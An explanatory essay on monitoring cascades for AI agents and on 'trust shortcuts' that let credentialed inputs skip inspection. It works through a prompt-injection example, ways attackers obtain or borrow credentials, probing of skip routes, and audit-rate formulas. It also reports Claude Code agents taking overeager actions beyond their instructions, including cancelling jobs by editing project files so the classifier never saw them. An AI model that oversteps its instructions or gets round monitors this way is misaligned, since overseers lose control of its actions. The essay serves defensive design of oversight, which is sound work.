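# Trust shortcuts in layered AI oversight: when a credential lets an input skip inspection

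## Layered monitoring and why some inputs skip it

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, opening web pages and sending files. Its operator usually wants to check those actions and the material the agent reads, but there is far too much for people to inspect. A common solution is a monitoring cascade, a series of checks ordered by how much time and computing they need. The early, quick checks settle most inputs, and only the rest reach the slower, more demanding ones. Online platforms screen posts and accounts in much the same way. Some cascades also have a rule that lets an input skip the demanding checks, whatever it contains, because of something attached to it, such as a valid signature or an entry on an approved list. Such a rule is a trust shortcut, and the thing that earns the exemption is a credential.

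*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of language models that sort security alerts, illustrates how few inputs reach the later layers of monitoring. In a two-day test, 422,509 logged events a day set off 4,732 signals from simple detectors. After the system merged related signals, 85 alerts a day went to a language model, about one for every five thousand events. The model kept 22 or 26 of them, depending on which model was used, and human analysts saw between 42 and 47 alerts a day. The rest of the analysts' alerts came from 21 rare and severe signals that bypassed the model. Those signals skipped a check to receive closer scrutiny, whereas an input that skips a check through a trust shortcut receives less.

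### One request through four checks

Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its email, its client files and the web, and places four checks between the agent and the outside world. The source check is an ordinary program that looks up where an input comes from and which credentials it carries, without reading the content. The fast filter is a small model that reads the content and scores it between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to do harm. Cases the filter cannot settle go to a reasoning model, a large language model that works through the whole case in writing before it decides. This third check is the deep inspection that a trust shortcut lets an input skip, and it takes far more computation than the filter. Finally, a human decides the cases that the reasoning model leaves open.

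An employee asks the agent to file the month's invoices. One invoice contains a line in white type on a white page, with an instruction to send the client's ledger to a web address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that an AI system reads and meant to divert the system from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a language model will score. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. It has no internal mechanism for separating the text it should obey from the text it should only read.

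Suppose the agent is deceived and proposes the upload. The source check has no record of the address. The fast filter returns 0.6 because the upload would send financial records outside the firm. The reasoning model compares the upload with the employee's request, which doesn't mention sending a ledger anywhere. But the firm sometimes sends ledgers to auditors, so the case goes to a human, who rejects the upload.

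The result would be different if the address belonged to a file-sharing service that the firm uses every day and that an administrator put on the approved list last year. The source check would find the service on the list, and the upload would go out without passing through the fast filter, which would have returned the same 0.6.

Auto mode, a setting of the coding agent Claude Code, works roughly as follows, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools on a fixed safe list run immediately. Shell commands, web requests and other actions with more potential for damage go to a fast yes-or-no filter, and a reasoning stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

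### Leaving by score and leaving by credential

An input can leave a cascade early because a check has examined it and classified it as harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for this kind of exit. The first check is a probe, a small classifier that needs little compute because it uses internal activations the monitored model already produces. The probe gives each prompt a score *s*, and the designers choose two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If *s* ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes. If *s* ≥ τ₂, the system treats it as an attack. A language model reads the prompt and decides only when τ₁ < *s* < τ₂. With thresholds that sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, the pair made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade needed only about a fiftieth of the language model's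 compute to outperform the language model alone.

That is a score-based exit rather than a trust shortcut, because the score comes from the content. A credential-based exit depends on a credential the input carries or on where the input comes from. An attacker can exploit a score-based exit only by rewording the harmful input until the filter gives it a low score, and the reworded version still has to work. With a credential-based exit, the attacker can leave the content unchanged but has to obtain a credential or find a holder who will pass the input along. Designers can test a filter by running it on known attacks and counting how many get through. No such test exists for an approved-list entry, because its value depends on who controls the approved service and what that party does later.

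Some designs inspect every message but apply a looser threshold to those with a credential. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer for agents that tags each piece of incoming text by origin, uses rules to filter for known attack patterns, and then has a small language model judge what remains, with stricter thresholds for less trusted sources. Messages from agents with a verified identity start with higher trust. If a stranger's message passes at risk scores up to 0.2 and a verified agent's at scores up to 0.5, the arrangement is a trust shortcut for messages that score between 0.2 and 0.5, because they get through only with the credential.

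### Why operators let inputs skip

The obvious reason is computing cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second model of comparable ability to watch every exchange could double the bill. A cascade lowers the average cost per input to *c*₁ + *p*·*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks and *p* is the share of inputs that go on to the expensive one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built to stop users from extracting weapons knowledge from a chatbot. Its cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the cheap check costs 1 unit, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, so the cheap check accounted for about 77% of the total and escalating fewer inputs would have saved little. A credential that lets an input skip the cheap check as well appeals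 to whoever pays because it avoids both costs.

The argument is somewhat weaker now because a later version of the same system replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe. According to Anthropic, the whole safeguard now adds about 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7% in the first generation. But only a company that runs the model itself can read the activations a probe needs, and the accounting firm rents its model from someone else.

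Delay is harder to eliminate. In the alert-sorting study, the simple detectors added 11 millionths of a second per event, and the language model added 0.9 or 6.1 seconds per alert. At those speeds, an agent that takes two hundred actions in an afternoon would spend between three and twenty minutes waiting if each action had to pass deep inspection first. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip design for small models, states that the small models placed around a large one, including those that screen prompts, largely determine how long the user waits.

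A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs it lets through. Tightening a check usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate. A cascade eases this tradeoff because the fast filter can send flagged inputs to the next stage instead of blocking them. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%.

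The reasoning stage raised the miss rate, because it can release inputs the filter caught but never sees those the filter passed. If the filter misses a share *m*₁ of harmful inputs and the reasoning stage wrongly releases a share *m*₂ of those it receives, the cascade as a whole misses 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂). On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% for the filter to 17% for the full cascade, which puts *m*₂ at about one in nine. The exact figures deserve little weight with so few cases, but the direction follows from the design. A trust shortcut gives harmful inputs another way through. The skipped checks in effect miss 100% of the harmful inputs that take it, and these misses won't appear in the operator's logs, because no check ran. One way to detect them is a random audit, meaning deep inspection of a randomly chosen share of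 the inputs entitled to skip it.

Human reviewers also tire, and they stop reading requests when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Every harmless request that a credential keeps out of the queue leaves reviewers a little more attention for the others.

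The best argument for trust shortcuts, though, is that they let a system use facts relevant to safety that are not in the content, not that they save effort. The accounting firm's nightly backup copies every client file to an outside server, and a filter that checks only the transfer cannot distinguish it from theft. It will raise the same false alarm each night until someone records that this transfer to this server is expected.

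### What a credential establishes

That record is an entry on an allowlist, a list of tools, commands, domains or accounts approved in advance. In its older use, an allowlist is a limit, and the system refuses everything that is not on it. In a cascade with a trust shortcut, the list becomes an exemption, and the system inspects only the inputs that are not on it. An entry that meant "our staff may use this file-sharing service" is now treated as the much stronger claim that "nothing we send there needs reading", though the administrator who added it may have meant only the first.

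A digital signature is a stronger kind of credential, but it proves less than its reputation suggests. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key and the exact contents of a file to compute a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature fits the file. If it does, someone with access to the private key signed exactly these contents, and nobody has altered them since. The contents may still be false or harmful, and the signer may not have read them. The key may have been stolen, or an attacker may be resending an old signed message. Linking the key to a named person or company requires separate evidence, usually a certificate signed by a third party.

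The same limits apply to attestations, which are signed statements that something has a certain origin or property. Signed provenance records, which describe the origin and history of a piece of data, are one example. The signature proves only that the signer made the statement. If the signer later loses control of the key or becomes untrustworthy, the credential can be revoked, meaning withdrawn before it expires, but this protects only systems that check for revocation.

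An authentic message can still be harmful if it contains a prompt injection. Zou and colleagues assume that no attacker can forge a signature without the private key, which is a standard and sound assumption. They also observe that an injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule that an operating system enforces. So if a search tool signs its replies and one reply quotes a web page with a hidden instruction, the signature on that reply will still verify.

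A source label shows where a text came from or how reliable its origin is. The labels in *AgentKernel* range from SYSTEM, which means full trust, through USER, TOOL and EXTERNAL down to UNTRUSTED. These labels record how a text arrived, which may not reveal who wrote it. For example, a stranger's email can reach the agent by a trusted route, the firm's own mail tool. Account status is a similar credential when a platform exempts posts from automated review because of who posted them.

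### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for protecting information in computers. One principle, complete mediation, requires a system to check authority for every access to every object. They wrote that designers should be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, and that any remembered results must be updated when someone's authority changes.

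A trust shortcut reuses an earlier decision. An administrator judged the file-sharing service once, and the source check applies that judgment to every later upload. Because the source check runs on every input, it arguably meets the letter of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. But they were concerned with who may open which file, a question that checking authority can settle. Checking an AI agent's authority settles much less. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, argues that designers long treated authorization as a stand-in for trust because a program with permission to do something would do it predictably. An agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. A permission check cannot distinguish these uses because both require the same permission.

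Practice had drifted from the principle of complete mediation well before AI agents existed. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the principles had become staples of the profession while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The overhead of checking every access is a likely reason.

Checking authority can fail even when it is done correctly, as a story from the 1970s shows. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed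 that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

The operating system had checked the access and correctly allowed it under its rules. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A trusted program is a confused deputy when someone with less authority leads it to misuse its own. Programming the compiler to reject the billing file by name would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user had no capability for the billing file and so could not have given the compiler the one it needed to write there.

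The accounting firm's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote the invoice has no right to send the ledger anywhere, but the agent does, and the destination is on the approved list. A source check that looks only at the agent and the address therefore lets the upload through. This problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" because it receives its user's wishes and a stranger's in the same form, as text. A check that compares the upload with what the employee asked for can still catch it, but in the example pipeline the reasoning model makes that comparison two steps after the point where the upload goes out because its address is approved.

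## How attackers use the skip, and how much protection it costs

The attacker could get the ledger out of the accounting firm because the firm had already approved the destination. Attackers can exploit a trust shortcut in four ways. The most direct is to obtain the credential. Anyone can open an account on the approved file-sharing service, and uploads to a stranger's account go to the same web address as uploads to the firm's own. An attacker who cannot obtain a credential may get a holder to carry the content, as when a stranger emails a hidden instruction and the firm's trusted mail tool delivers it to the agent. A credential may also remain in force after the reason for granting it is gone. If a supplier closes and lets its web domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain while it is still on the firm's approved list. Finally, the harm may come from something the credential doesn't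 cover. A camera's signature on a photograph of a staged car accident is valid because it certifies only that the camera took the picture.

Airport security has a similar exemption. PreCheck, a programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), gives a lighter search to passengers who have passed a background check. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, modelled a lane of this kind for the research organisation RAND and considered three ways for terrorists to exploit it. They could join the programme themselves, dupe or coerce a member into carrying a weapon, or recruit an existing member. Nezar Hindawi used a duped carrier in 1986, when he hid a time bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge.

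These routes need different defences. A stricter background check keeps some attackers out of the programme but doesn't stop a duped member, who is honest and will pass any check. Jackson and colleagues therefore assumed that members would always receive at least a quarter of the normal screening, a figure they admit is arbitrary. For members who turn to terrorism later, they suggested repeating the background check once or twice a year at partly random times, because an attacker can predict how long a credential will last if it is renewed on a fixed annual date. Preventing harm through a property the credential doesn't attest to requires checking that property directly, which better vetting of holders doesn't do.

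Random rechecks also leave gaps. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (Kantor and Roberts, 2025) discusses a US federal agency's advice to recheck a randomly chosen tenth of employees every year. The agency inferred that this would cover everyone within ten years. But because the draw can pick the same person more than once, about 35% of employees (0.9¹⁰) would go all ten years without a recheck. Expiry dates on credentials avoid this problem but make rechecks predictable, which Jackson and colleagues warn about. An operator can combine expiry dates with random rechecks.

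### The loss when nothing checks the skip route

Let *c* be the chance that an attack carries the credential, and let *m* be the miss rate of deep inspection. Suppose that nothing else checks the inputs that skip. An attack with the credential then always gets through. An attack without it, which has probability 1 − *c*, gets through with probability *m*. The overall miss rate is therefore

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m* = *m* + *c*(1 − *m*).

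The second form separates what deep inspection would have missed anyway, *m*, from what the shortcut adds, *c*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 0.05, a round number below the rates measured for coding agents, the overall miss rate is 6.9% if 2% of attacks carry the credential. Most operators would probably accept that in return for the computing they save. If half of attacks carry the credential, the miss rate is 52.5%, and even perfect inspection would only lower it to 50%.

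So almost everything depends on *c*, which is much harder to measure than *m*. An operator might count how many of the attacks in last year's logs had the credential, but those logs omit the attacks that skipped inspection. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks carried the credential. Deep inspection catches about 47 of the other 50. None of those 47 had the credential, so the operator estimates that *c* is zero.

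Even complete logs would be misleading, because they date from before the credential let an input skip inspection, when attackers had less reason to seek it. The operations researcher Barnett (2003) raised this objection to a planned US system for picking out risky passengers by data mining, a method that works best when patterns in past data persist. Testing on ordinary traffic has the same problem. Most senders are harmless and did not choose their route to avoid a check, so the share of traffic that carries a credential is very weak evidence of what an attacker would do.

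*Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a paper on passenger screening, divides each passenger's category into a part that an attacker can't control, the risk level that the screener assigns, and a part that the attacker can, such as the choice of flight. The screener can reason from probabilities about the first part, but has to assume that the attacker will choose whatever works best for the second. An account that anyone can open for free is like the choice of flight, so *c* will approach 1 among attackers who know about the skip. A signing key in well-guarded hardware is closer to the risk level, at least until someone steals the key or persuades its owner to sign something. Testing on ordinary traffic won't show the difference between these two credentials. A better test is to give testers a description of the shortcut, a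 budget and some time, and count how often they get the credential.

### What random audits catch

Now add random audits of a share *a* of the inputs on the skip route. The operator stops an attack on this route only if the audit selects it and the inspection then recognises it, which has probability *a*(1 − *m*). The miss rate on the skip route falls from 1 to

1 − *a*(1 − *m*).

With *a* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.05, that is 90.5%. An attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 37% chance (0.905¹⁰) of getting all ten through. On average, about 9.5 attempts (0.905/0.095) succeed before one fails.

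Whether this is good enough depends on how many successes the attacker needs. A spammer needs thousands, and if the operator revokes the credential at the first catch, an average of 9.5 messages per account may be too few to be profitable. Someone who wants the accounting firm's ledger needs only one upload, and a 10% audit gives the firm less than a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. These figures assume that the audit finishes before the input takes effect. An operator who audits afterwards avoids the delay, but the attempt that gets caught has also succeeded, so the average rises to about 10.5.

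The selection for a second check has to be unpredictable. According to the instructions given to security directors in the survey that Kantor and Roberts describe, a second check on 30% of people adds very little if people can predict or avoid it, but about 30% of its full benefit if the choice is random. Staff find it hard to keep the choice random. One security director told the researchers about a light that was supposed to pick lanes at random for extra screening but mostly went through them in turn. Checking every *n*th visitor is no better, because a team of three can count the interval and arrange its places in the queue. This should be easier in an AI pipeline, because software can draw a new random number for every input. An operator could still get it wrong by auditing a fixed tenth of accounts, which would permanently exempt the rest.

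Audits also supply some of the missing evidence about *c*, but only slowly. Kantor and Roberts give the example of a stadium that re-searches 10% of the visitors it has already cleared. If visitors bring 30 forbidden items to an event and the first search misses 30% of them, the second search will find about one, too few for a useful estimate. Similarly, suppose an operator audits 1,000 exempt inputs and finds no attack. Even if deep inspection were perfect, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of exempt inputs, or 3,000 in a million.

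Operators will want to audit riskier credentials more often, but they can overdo it. An abstract reprinted in Schneier (2010), *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*, shows mathematically that screening people at least in proportion to their prior probability of being an attacker is no more efficient than uniform random sampling, because screeners keep rechecking the same innocent people with high prior probabilities. The best strategy is to screen in proportion to the square root of the probability, so a credential whose holders are 100 times as likely to be attackers would get 10 times the audits. This assumes the probabilities are known and fixed, but an attacker who can choose between credentials will change them.

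### The audit rate that removes the attacker's gain

How high would *a* have to be for the skip to offer an attacker no advantage? Let *G* be the value of one successful attack to the attacker, and let *K* be the cost of the credential. On the ordinary route the attacker expects to gain *mG*. On the skip route the expected gain is [1 − *a*(1 − *m*)]*G* − *K*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of the skip:

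(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)*G* − *K*.

This reaches zero when

*a* = 1 − *K*/(*G*(1 − *m*)).

If *K* is larger than *G*(1 − *m*), the formula gives a negative rate. Getting the credential then takes more than it is worth to the attacker, so the operator needs no audits for this purpose.

Suppose a stolen ledger is worth $1,000 to the attacker, a credential costs $200 and *m* is 0.05. The audit rate *a* is then 1 − 200/950, or about 79%. If the firm has 10,000 exempt inputs a month and deep inspection costs 2 cents each, inspecting everything would cost $200. The audits cost $158, so the shortcut saves $42. In general, the shortcut saves a fraction 1 − *a* = *K*/(*G*(1 − *m*)) of the full inspection cost, which is proportional to the price of the credential. With a $20 credential the firm would save about 2%, and with a free account it would save nothing, because it would have to inspect every input.

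For a $900 credential, the formula gives an audit rate of only 5%, but it assumes that each credential is good for one attack. Suppose instead that the attacker can reuse it until an audit catches an attack and the operator revokes it. A credential then lasts for 1/(*a*(1 − *m*)) attempts on average, so its cost per attempt is *Ka*(1 − *m*), and the skip loses its advantage at *a* = *G*/(*G* + *K*). That raises the audit rate only from 79% to 83% for the $200 credential, but from 5% to 53% for the $900 one. If the operator never revokes credentials, the cost per attempt shrinks towards zero and only full inspection removes the advantage.

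The rate the formula gives only makes attackers indifferent between the two routes, and deep inspection still misses a share *m* of what they send. Also, *G* is the attacker's gain, which can be far smaller than the victim's loss. By this formula, a vandal who would pay $50 to delete a company's records is easy to deter, but the vandal can do enormous damage if deterrence fails, which is a reason to limit what any exempt input can do.

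Raising *K* is often more practical than auditing most of the traffic. To deter terrorists from applying to a trusted-traveller programme, Jackson and colleagues suggest in-person interviews and a real chance of arrest. Similarly, in Song and Zhuang's (2017) model of PreCheck, an adversary does not apply if the screening is strict enough or the benefits are too small. But arrest is a weak threat against an anonymous attacker on the internet, and an operator who demands interviews from every tool developer will have fewer tools.

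### Carnival Booth and the problem of probing

In the formulas so far, the attacker knows which inputs skip inspection. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) showed how a group could find this out in the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airports had used since 1999. To find high-risk passengers, CAPS compared each passenger with a secret profile and selected those with the highest scores, plus a few people at random, for a thorough search. Everyone else skipped that search and only went through a metal detector and answered basic questions.

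Passengers could tell when CAPS had selected them, so keeping the profile secret did not protect it. A terrorist group could send its members on flights with nothing illegal in their bags and note which of them received a thorough search. These trial runs carried almost no risk, since security staff had no reason to arrest an unarmed passenger. The group would then give the real mission to a member who had flown repeatedly without being selected. Chakrabarti and Strauss stress that a profile may identify most individual terrorists and still fail against a group, which needs only one member to get past it.

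They compared CAPS with a system that spends the same effort on random searches. Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly, so that random selection gives every attacker an 8% chance of a thorough search. If CAPS instead selects 6% by profile and 2% at random, a member who reliably escapes the profile has only a 2% chance. They assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and the basic check catches 25%. Random selection then catches 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29% of armed attackers, while CAPS catches 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26% of those who escape the profile. The profile does better than random selection only if it selects the attacker more than 6% of the time.

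No real group can run unlimited trials, so "Carnival Booth" simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of trial flights and each assumed distribution of scores. After four flights without selection, CAPS performed worse than random searches. After six, the scores were useless. This held even when the assumed profile gave terrorists an average score of 70 out of 100 and other passengers an average of 20. Real scores were not available, and the detection rates of 75% and 25% are guesses, so the exact number of flights means little.

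The gap is only three percentage points because the basic check catches most of the attackers who are caught in both systems. If passengers whom CAPS passed over had faced no check, random selection would have caught 6% of attackers and the beaten profile 1.5%. That case is closer to an AI pipeline in which an input skips every later check.

Chakrabarti and Strauss made two recommendations that carry over fairly well to AI oversight. The first was to hide the selection, for instance with a scanner that staff could switch on without the passenger noticing. In an AI pipeline, the response time may reveal the skip, since deep inspection can add seconds. An operator would have to delay exempt inputs to conceal it, which gives up part of the skip's benefit. The second was to improve the check that everyone faces. Raising that check's detection rate from 25% to 40% raised the random system's overall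 rate from 29% to 42.8%. They also observed that searches for objects are hard to probe, because an attacker has to bring a bomb to test whether one gets through. Similarly, an attacker can learn whether an account is exempt by sending harmless messages, but has to send something harmful to learn whether a filter will catch it.

### When a trusted lane improves security

Later work on trusted travellers reached a more favourable result, mainly because it accounted for the effort that an exemption saves. In the model by Jackson and colleagues, total screening effort stays constant, so any effort saved on members goes to everyone else. The chance of detecting a weapon rises with effort *r* as 1 − e^(−*r*), so extra effort brings diminishing returns. If screening initially detects 60% of weapons and half of travellers are members, halving the effort spent on each member lowers detection to about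 37% in the members' lane and raises it to about 75% in the public one.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many attackers apply. Jackson and colleagues considered a case where ordinary screening catches 80 of every 100 terrorists and a background check turns away 70% of those who apply. If half the public applies and no terrorists do, the number of terrorists who get through falls from 20 to 8.9. If a quarter of the terrorists apply, it falls to 13.3, and if all of them do, to 19.6. If only a tenth of the public applies, the programme doesn't help once a quarter of the terrorists apply, because it saves too little screening effort to make up for the terrorists it lets in.

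These results assume the best possible setting of the members' lane, which planners could choose only if they knew how many terrorists would apply. By the same formulas, planners who expected none and cut members' screening by the maximum of 75% would let about 26 through if all the terrorists applied, which is worse than having no programme. The model also takes the share of terrorists who apply as given. Rejected applicants lose nothing in the model, so a rational group would have everyone apply. The group could then send only those who had passed, as Chakrabarti and Strauss described. If the check turns away 70% of terrorists, five independent applications give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Jackson and colleagues do expect the risk of arrest to deter some applicants in real programmes.

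The miss-rate formula can take in this argument. Let *m*′ be the miss rate of deep inspection after the operator has spent the savings on improving it. A shortcut with no checks on the skip route reduces the overall miss rate when *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*′ < *m*, which is the same as

*c* < (*m* − *m*′)/(1 − *m*′).

The right-hand side can never exceed *m*, even if the savings make deep inspection perfect. An unchecked route can therefore improve security only if the share of attacks that carry the credential is smaller than the share that deep inspection already misses. If *m* is 5%, for example, the route can help only if fewer than 5% of attacks carry the credential. The better the existing inspection, the harder a shortcut is to justify on security grounds. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in their airport model.

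Estimates for the real PreCheck programme are mildly positive. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) puts the chance that a checkpoint stops a bomber at 25% without PreCheck and 30% with half of passengers using it. The estimate assumes that the programme lowers detection by nearly 40% for low-risk passengers and raises it by close to 30% for high-risk ones. These figures imply that roughly one bomber in seven would be in the PreCheck lane, and the benefit would disappear at about three in seven. The inputs are judgments converted into percentages, not measurements. An earlier study by the same two researchers, whose summary is reprinted in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (Schneier, 2016), found that randomly sending some PreCheck passengers back to the regular lines made little difference either way. This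 seems to be only weak evidence against random audits of trust shortcuts, because the study modelled the checkpoint as one layer among many, whereas a trust shortcut may have no other layer behind it. There is also little field evidence. The US government's audit office, GAO, reported that TSA had not tested the overall effectiveness of Managed Inclusion, a process that moved some regular passengers into the PreCheck lanes.

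Two other models show how much the design of the lighter lane matters. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) considered a system that searches high-risk passengers by hand and sends the rest through a scanner. This system beat one without profiling on cost, detection and the paper's other measures only if the profiler was good enough relative to the scanner. With a separately tuned scanner for each group, profiling brought benefits even when the scanners were good. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* found that the best profiling system does at least as well as none even when attackers manipulate their profile. This is only limited reassurance, because a screener free to choose the best settings can presumably give the profile almost no weight. In both models, passengers who look harmless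 still go through a scanner.

Chakrabarti and Strauss are right when attackers can easily test their status, the result stays the same from one attempt to the next, and one exempt member is enough. The defenders of trusted lanes are right when the credential is hard for attackers to get, its holders still face some check, and the operator uses what it saves to inspect everyone else. At the accounting firm, nearly all of these conditions favor an attacker who uses the approved file-sharing service. An account there is free, an attacker can test the route with a harmless file, and the upload faces no further check. Nothing obliges the firm to use the computing it saves to inspect its other uploads.

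## Pre-approved actions in coding agents

The entry on the accounting firm's list exempted a destination. Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, also let developers exempt actions, such as a particular command or any edit inside a particular folder. Developers usually do this to avoid answering the same question dozens of times a day. Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic has published which actions its auto mode inspects, and outside researchers have since tested it.

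### From the safe list to the classifier

In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves most file edits, network requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) one at a time. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, hands most of these decisions to software.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test and clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent starts by opening the test file. File reading is on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, so it runs immediately, as do text search and code navigation. The developer's own rules apply at the same point, so if the developer has told Claude Code always to allow a code formatter, the formatter runs without inspection too.

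The agent then rewrites a few lines of the program. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without calling the classifier, so the credential here is the file's location. Anthropic says it allows this because checking every edit would slow down routine coding, and because developers can review the edits later through version control, which records each change and can undo it.

Finally, the agent issues a command to delete branches from the team's shared server. This command goes to the classifier, as do calls to outside tools and edits outside the project folder. The classifier's fast filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the deletion, the reasoning stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, which is to reason carefully. Anthropic's log of real incidents includes a similar case. Anthropic says auto mode would block that deletion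 because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands and their arguments. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by claiming, say, that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file may contain a prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, including the prose and tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

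Because of this omission, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query result or made it up. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule slightly. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now checks for unrecorded changes to the code before running a command that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier.

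A separate probe scans tool outputs, including file contents, web pages and command results, before the agent reads them. When something resembles an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request. The probe is needed even for tools on the safe list, because reading a file changes nothing on the computer but can change what the agent does next. To succeed, an injection normally has to get past the probe and mislead the agent into issuing a command that the classifier, which hasn't read the injected text, will accept. An injection that needs only an ordinary edit inside the project folder doesn't have to get past the classifier.

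Trajectory Labs tested these defences for Anthropic in July 2026, making ten attempts at each of 72 injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much the probe or the classifier adds.

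### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees. The second was the 52 real overeager actions mentioned earlier, in which the agent pursued the user's goal but overstepped its instructions. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

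| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage released roughly 4% of the leaks that the filter had caught, compared with about 11% of the overeager actions.

Anthropic's account of the misses helps explain why the classifier did worse on overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A leak to an outside server seldom comes with anything that looks like consent. When the classifier wrongly infers consent, it treats an approval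 as broader than the approver meant, as a source check does when its allowlist is too broad.

Nine misses in 52 cases would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

### Dangerous actions that skip the classifier

A classifier's miss rate covers only the actions it receives. In the miss formula from the previous section, *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*, let *c* now be the share of dangerous actions that skip the classifier because they match an allow rule or are project edits. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's evaluation gives no value for *c*, but if it were 20% and the classifier missed 17% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 33.6%, about twice the published 17%. Halving the classifier's miss rate would lower the total to 26.8%, and halving the share that skips would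 lower it to 25.3%.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in a stress test. They gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling stale computing jobs or deleting old files, in which the permitted targets sat next to similar forbidden ones. The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something outside the permitted set. Of these, 51 skipped the classifier because they were edits to project files. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91. So *c* was 36%, *m* was 70% and the overall miss rate was 81%.

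When the agent couldn't find the command that normally deletes a stored file or cancels a job, it opened the project file that listed these items and removed the entry. This had the same effect without running a shell command, though the agent was not trying to evade inspection. Anthropic's argument about version control is weaker for files like these, because restoring the text later may not bring back a job that has stopped.

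Ji and colleagues caution that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. They deliberately made their tasks ambiguous, and their simulated environments kept the lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. In a project that contains only source code, *c* would presumably be much lower.

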